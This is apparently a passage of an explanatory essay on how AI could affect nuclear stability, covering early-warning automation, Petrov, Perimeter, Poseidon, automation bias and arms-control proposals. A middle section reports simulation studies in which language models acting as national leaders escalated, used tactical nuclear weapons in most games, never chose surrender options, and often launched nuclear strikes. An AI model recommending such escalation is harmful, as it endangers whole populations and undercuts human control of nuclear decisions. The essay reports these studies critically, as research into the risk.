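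That reply is persuasive, but it makes the theory hard to test. If AI has an effect only through politics, almost any war or near miss will fit both accounts. VRYAN fits both because Soviet leaders already feared an American attack when they built it, and the program made that fear worse. Talmadge's evidence is also limited because it comes from technologies that did not advise leaders, so it may underrate systems that shape how a government sees a crisis.

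### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can at least test whether AI advisers behave like the ones in the stories, and most such tests use large language models, the software behind chatbots. In an early test, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of different nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear steps. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behavior in 12 later models.

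Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test in *AI Arms and Influence*, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash leading two invented nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because a rule that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear moves to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

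Misperception was common, though not always of the kind that Johnson fears. Gemini tended to expect more aggression than it met, which is the error that drives a spiral, while GPT-5.2 tended to expect less. In one game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, just before GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a time limit, compared with 17 per cent of its open-ended games. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

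The game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so a model that held back was likely to lose. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence about what the same models would advise if they could lose everything by using a nuclear weapon. Payne also cautions that, with only 21 games, not all of the findings are statistically robust.

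Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the possibility of retaliation. Nine models each made one decision at the end of a scripted crisis in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Five of them launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every scenario and language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive to wording. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. This shows how fragile a model's restraint can be, but we can learn little about deterrence from an experiment in which the target cannot retaliate.

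The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found that models recommended nuclear use far less often. It put multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The models chose a threat or a strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect real doctrine.

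The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The questions allowed no back-and-forth with an opponent and left out choices such as private signalling or asking for more information. There was also no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more consistent.

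All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in each of Touchent's conditions, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's tournament, and almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study. These figures measure different things, but they differ enough to suggest that a test's rules and wording matter at least as much as the model.

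This instability matters more to Johnson's argument than the aggression does. If a government cannot predict what its own AI adviser will recommend, its rival is even less able to, and each can more easily imagine the worst. But his story also depends on leaders approving an attack five minutes after the software suggests it. None of the three studies tested that step, because the model's answer was final and no president or general could refuse it.

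## The case that the danger depends on secure arsenals and on how early warning is automated

Johnson's scenarios begin after governments have given their leaders poorly tested software. Horowitz, in his 2026 article, thinks whether a government would do that depends largely on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. A government that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to accept a faster but less reliable system, but one that expects to lose its missiles or its leaders at the start of a war may decide the risk is worth taking.

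### Why secure states should hold back

Horowitz assumes that officers distrust weapons they cannot fully test and that leaders want control over escalation. On the second point he follows the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues that leaders avoid limiting their options in a crisis because they want to keep a way out. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself would remove that way out.

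Officers and leaders in states with vulnerable arsenals presumably want the same things as those in secure states, but they face a different risk. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explain the difference by distinguishing false positives, which report attacks that are not happening, from false negatives, which miss real ones. A state that can retaliate after being hit can tolerate a false negative and wait for better evidence, but one that cannot retaliate has to fear a missed attack more. American officials, they report, worry mainly about false positives. Chinese officials worry more about false negatives because they doubt that they could detect a surprise strike on their nuclear forces, and China has invested heavily in AI to speed up detection.

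In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz advised listeners to worry less about the United States than about North Korea. But he conceded that perhaps only the United States has a reliable second strike, since Russia and China have feared an American attack on their leadership for decades. If that is right, the argument that secure arsenals reduce the danger applies to very few countries.

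He gives a separate reason to worry about autocracies. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and automation reduces the number of people who could disobey an order. This second motive makes the theory harder to test, because Russia and North Korea are both autocracies. If either automated its nuclear forces, fear of the United States and fear of its own officers would explain the decision equally well.

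### Russia's Poseidon

Russia has gone further than other nuclear powers towards uncrewed nuclear weapons. Its Poseidon torpedo is nuclear-powered, carries a nuclear warhead and steers itself to its target. Vladimir Putin confirmed the project in 2018 and presented it as an answer to American missile defences. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Russian leaders fear that the United States could neutralise their nuclear deterrent by combining those defences with long-range precision weapons. The United States, by contrast, planned to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber, and the general in charge of its bomber force said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop" for nuclear missions.

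The contrast fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Judged by its warhead count, Russia would be among the secure states. The theory is about a state's confidence in its arsenal, so Putin's complaints about missile defence can explain the mismatch, but a leader might also make such complaints to justify a weapon he wanted for other reasons. Poseidon's autonomy may also be modest, since ordinary missiles are uncrewed too, and Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon can choose its own target.

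The bigger risk would come from sending such weapons out on patrol. In theory, Poseidon could wait near the American coast for years with nobody aboard to stop a malfunction or a hacker. Even if Russia launched it deliberately, the torpedo would need more than a day and a half to reach New York, and the two governments might have agreed to stop fighting by then. Russia would gain only a little security in return for these risks, because a torpedo cannot reach inland targets.

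### When a rival's AI weakens a second strike

A state's confidence in its arsenal partly depends on its rival's AI. Drones could follow the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and software could combine the drones' data with other intelligence almost immediately. Sensors in narrow waters, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. A state that had felt secure might no longer feel so once its rival built these systems.

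Horowitz doubts that such tracking would permit a disarming strike. An attacker would have to locate every launcher at the same moment, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. One surviving launcher could destroy a city, so a sensible attacker would probably hesitate.

The defender cannot count on that hesitation, however, because it does not know how well its rival's software works. As a precaution, it may ready its missiles to launch more quickly. The rival then has a stronger reason to find the launchers quickly, because the defender could fire by mistake. Each round of this escalation spiral leaves the defender less sure of its second strike. Horowitz's theory therefore offers lasting reassurance only if tracking improves slowly or the stronger side limits what it builds.

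### Petrov and Perimeter

The best-known false alarm shows what human judgment can add to a warning system. In 1983 the Soviet satellite network Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. A siren sounded, and the system gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had what he later called "a funny feeling" in his gut. He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

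Around the same period, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automated system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the military ever fully deployed it. In the usual version, officers would switch it on during a crisis, and it would then operate as follows:

1. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
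2. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff.
3. If no order to stop came within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, it would transfer launch authority to officers in a bunker.
4. Those officers could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

Perimeter fits Horowitz's theory, because the Soviet Union built it for leaders who feared a first strike would kill them. But former Soviet officers told interviewers that it was also meant to calm those leaders. If they knew retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would not have to fire on an ambiguous warning. Moscow kept Perimeter secret from Washington, so it could not deter an American attack. An insecure state's automation can therefore reduce the pressure to launch early, although it adds the risk that the system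 will fail.

### What warning software can learn

Modern warning software would learn from examples. Because nobody has examples of a nuclear attack, developers have to use simulations, which may leave out features that distinguish a real attack. Horowitz replies that human operators train on simulated attacks too, so the software should be compared with them. He is more confident about using software to detect a launch, which is a fairly distinct event, than about letting it take over judgement in a crisis.

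Militaries have watched many missile tests and can compare a new heat signature with old ones, but they have no similar record of the signs that a government has decided to attack. A country preparing a first strike may look much like one that fears a first strike and is preparing to retaliate. Software could detect that a rival's behaviour was unusual without being able to distinguish between these two cases.

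An adversary could also feed the sensors false data designed to fool the software, or tamper with its training data. Third parties could do the same to provoke a war, as in Johnson's account of catalytic war.

The remaining safeguard is the judgment of a person like Petrov, which automation bias can weaken. In flight-simulator experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed problems it did not flag and followed its advice even when valid instruments contradicted it. As a simple precaution, Horowitz and colleagues suggest that missile-warning systems show operators what the sensors measured and leave the interpretation to them. Oko's screen could have shown that the satellite had detected a flash and left Petrov to decide whether it was a missile.

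In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is most likely to trust a machine too much. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in a simulated military task. Participants gave a first answer and could change it after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust its advice, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and those who knew the most judged the advice better.

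The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make a warning officer more dangerous. It is weaker evidence that thorough training would solve the problem, because the experiment compared people who already knew different amounts about AI. The participants were also members of the public identifying aircraft, with no war at stake.

### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Horowitz expects whole militaries to go through something similar as a technology matures. In the first stage, people overestimate what it can do. This is the most dangerous period for nuclear stability, because a military may rely on warning software that is not ready, or a government may take chances in a crisis because it overrates its surveillance.

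Accidents and disappointments then lead to a second stage, in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it too little. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to the better breech-loading and repeating rifles available. In a missile-warning centre, the equivalent mistake would be to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz thinks a little undertrust may still be useful there, to guard against automation bias.

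In the third stage, which he calls calibration, experience brings trust into line with what the technology can do. Operators might reach this stage with software that detects launches, because tests and space launches show them when it is right, but they will get almost no such feedback on software that assesses whether an attack is coming. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that good performance in peacetime could persuade leaders to trust a system that had never been used in the situation it was built for. A military could therefore believe it had reached the third stage while it was still in the first.

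### What a few minutes are worth

AI could also make early warning safer. If software recognises a launch sooner, leaders have longer to think before the missiles land. The software could help them check the warning against other sources, too.

Suppose a sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. In quiet times, the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. Over a million such days, the sensor would catch nearly all of the 10 attacks but also give about 100 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

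Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day of a severe crisis is 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and give about one false alarm, so the same alarm would now mean a 99 per cent chance of attack.

Now suppose the leaders wait for a second sensor, equally good and fully independent of the first. It would miss about one of those 99 real attacks, and it would almost certainly detect nothing during the one false alarm. If it detects nothing, the chance that the attack is real is therefore about 50 per cent.

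| Situation | Chance before the alarm | After one alarm | If the second sensor stays silent | If the second sensor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% | Over 99.99% |

A few more minutes could lower a government's confidence that it is under attack from near certainty to 50-50, the odds Petrov gave. They could also remove almost all doubt that the attack is real, and a government that feared losing its arsenal might then fire.

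The benefit depends on the sensors being independent. If the same software interprets both, one mistake or successful deception could trigger two alarms. The benefit also depends on how the military sets the sensors. A state that feared missing an attack might set its sensor to catch 99.9 per cent of attacks and accept a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. A single alarm in a crisis would then mean a 91 per cent chance of attack instead of 99 per cent, and the state would face ten times as many false alarms.

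The probability of an attack before an alarm sounds matters most in judging whether the alarm is real, but no sensor can measure it, so leaders have to estimate it from intelligence and their own fears. A modern system fed biased information, as VRYAN was, could raise that estimate and make a later false alarm look convincing.

### Threats that run themselves

Horowitz's theory assumes that leaders want to keep control, but they may sometimes gain by giving it up. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could make a nuclear threat more believable. A leader's threat to start a suicidal war is hard to believe, but fear of the consequences would not stop a computer programmed to retaliate. A government that switches on such a system gives up control, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

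*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments in Britain. Each uses a hypothetical scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

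In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of a Russian nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people and milder wording, confirmed that automation made the threat more credible but found no statistically significant change in willingness to defy it. In the third, 117 members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, but their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have expected voters to forgive them for backing down.

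Participants in the experiments are told that British and American intelligence has confirmed that the system is on. A real government would struggle to prove this because outsiders cannot inspect the software. If it failed, it would have given up control without convincing anyone that it had. The experiments therefore show that an automated threat could work if people believed it, but not that such a threat would be worth making.

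The temptation is still a problem for the theory, because a secure arsenal removes one motive for dangerous automation but leaves another. Russia in this scenario is trying to keep conquered territory, and its leaders could want an automated threat even if they had full confidence in their second strike.

### What governments promise and what they build

Governments that have spoken publicly on this have mostly promised to keep people in charge. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though the interviewer in Texas National Security Review's podcast pointed out that the published account of their agreement was only a couple of sentences long. AI Frontiers notes that an American defence law for fiscal 2025 calls for a human in the loop. Arms Control Association's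 *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that governments have not agreed on what a human in the loop means, or on how to hold each other to the principle.

Nobody has a good way to verify these promises. Governments found it hard to let rivals count their missiles, and Horowitz does not expect them to open their nuclear software to inspection. The promises also allow dangerous policies. Under launch on warning or predelegation, a person still decides, but may do so in minutes and based on a machine's report.

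In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing AI can make nuclear war more likely by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. If they are right, a president with full authority over a launch could still start a war by mistake. Their argument also qualifies the claim that faster detection gives leaders more time to decide, since they may spend the added minutes sorting through extra information.

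Current American projects mostly concern the information that reaches decision-makers. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, though efforts to improve the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems continue. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes a Pentagon plan to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find threats that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Such tools could prevent another false alarm like the one Petrov faced, provided that operators still question their output.

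The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews of these systems. These regular, independent reviews examine how an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. Each country can carry one out alone, without trusting its rivals or showing them its software. A review would have to cover intelligence and targeting tools as well as launch systems, because AI can influence a decision long before anyone considers firing.

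The Arms Control Association makes a more ambitious proposal, in which the major nuclear powers would formally commit themselves to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and discuss automatic "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. They would also move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would help even if the software never improved, because leaders who do not have to fire within minutes have time to check a warning against a second sensor.

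Under Horowitz's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents, governments would only have to share information. He expects it to work best in peacetime. Governments may fear that sharing would expose their capabilities or help a rival improve its systems. He also favours a shared commitment to human control over nuclear launches, but warns that states with insecure arsenals may refuse because they see automatic retaliation as protection. Russia has made no such commitment, and its Perimeter system may still exist in some form.
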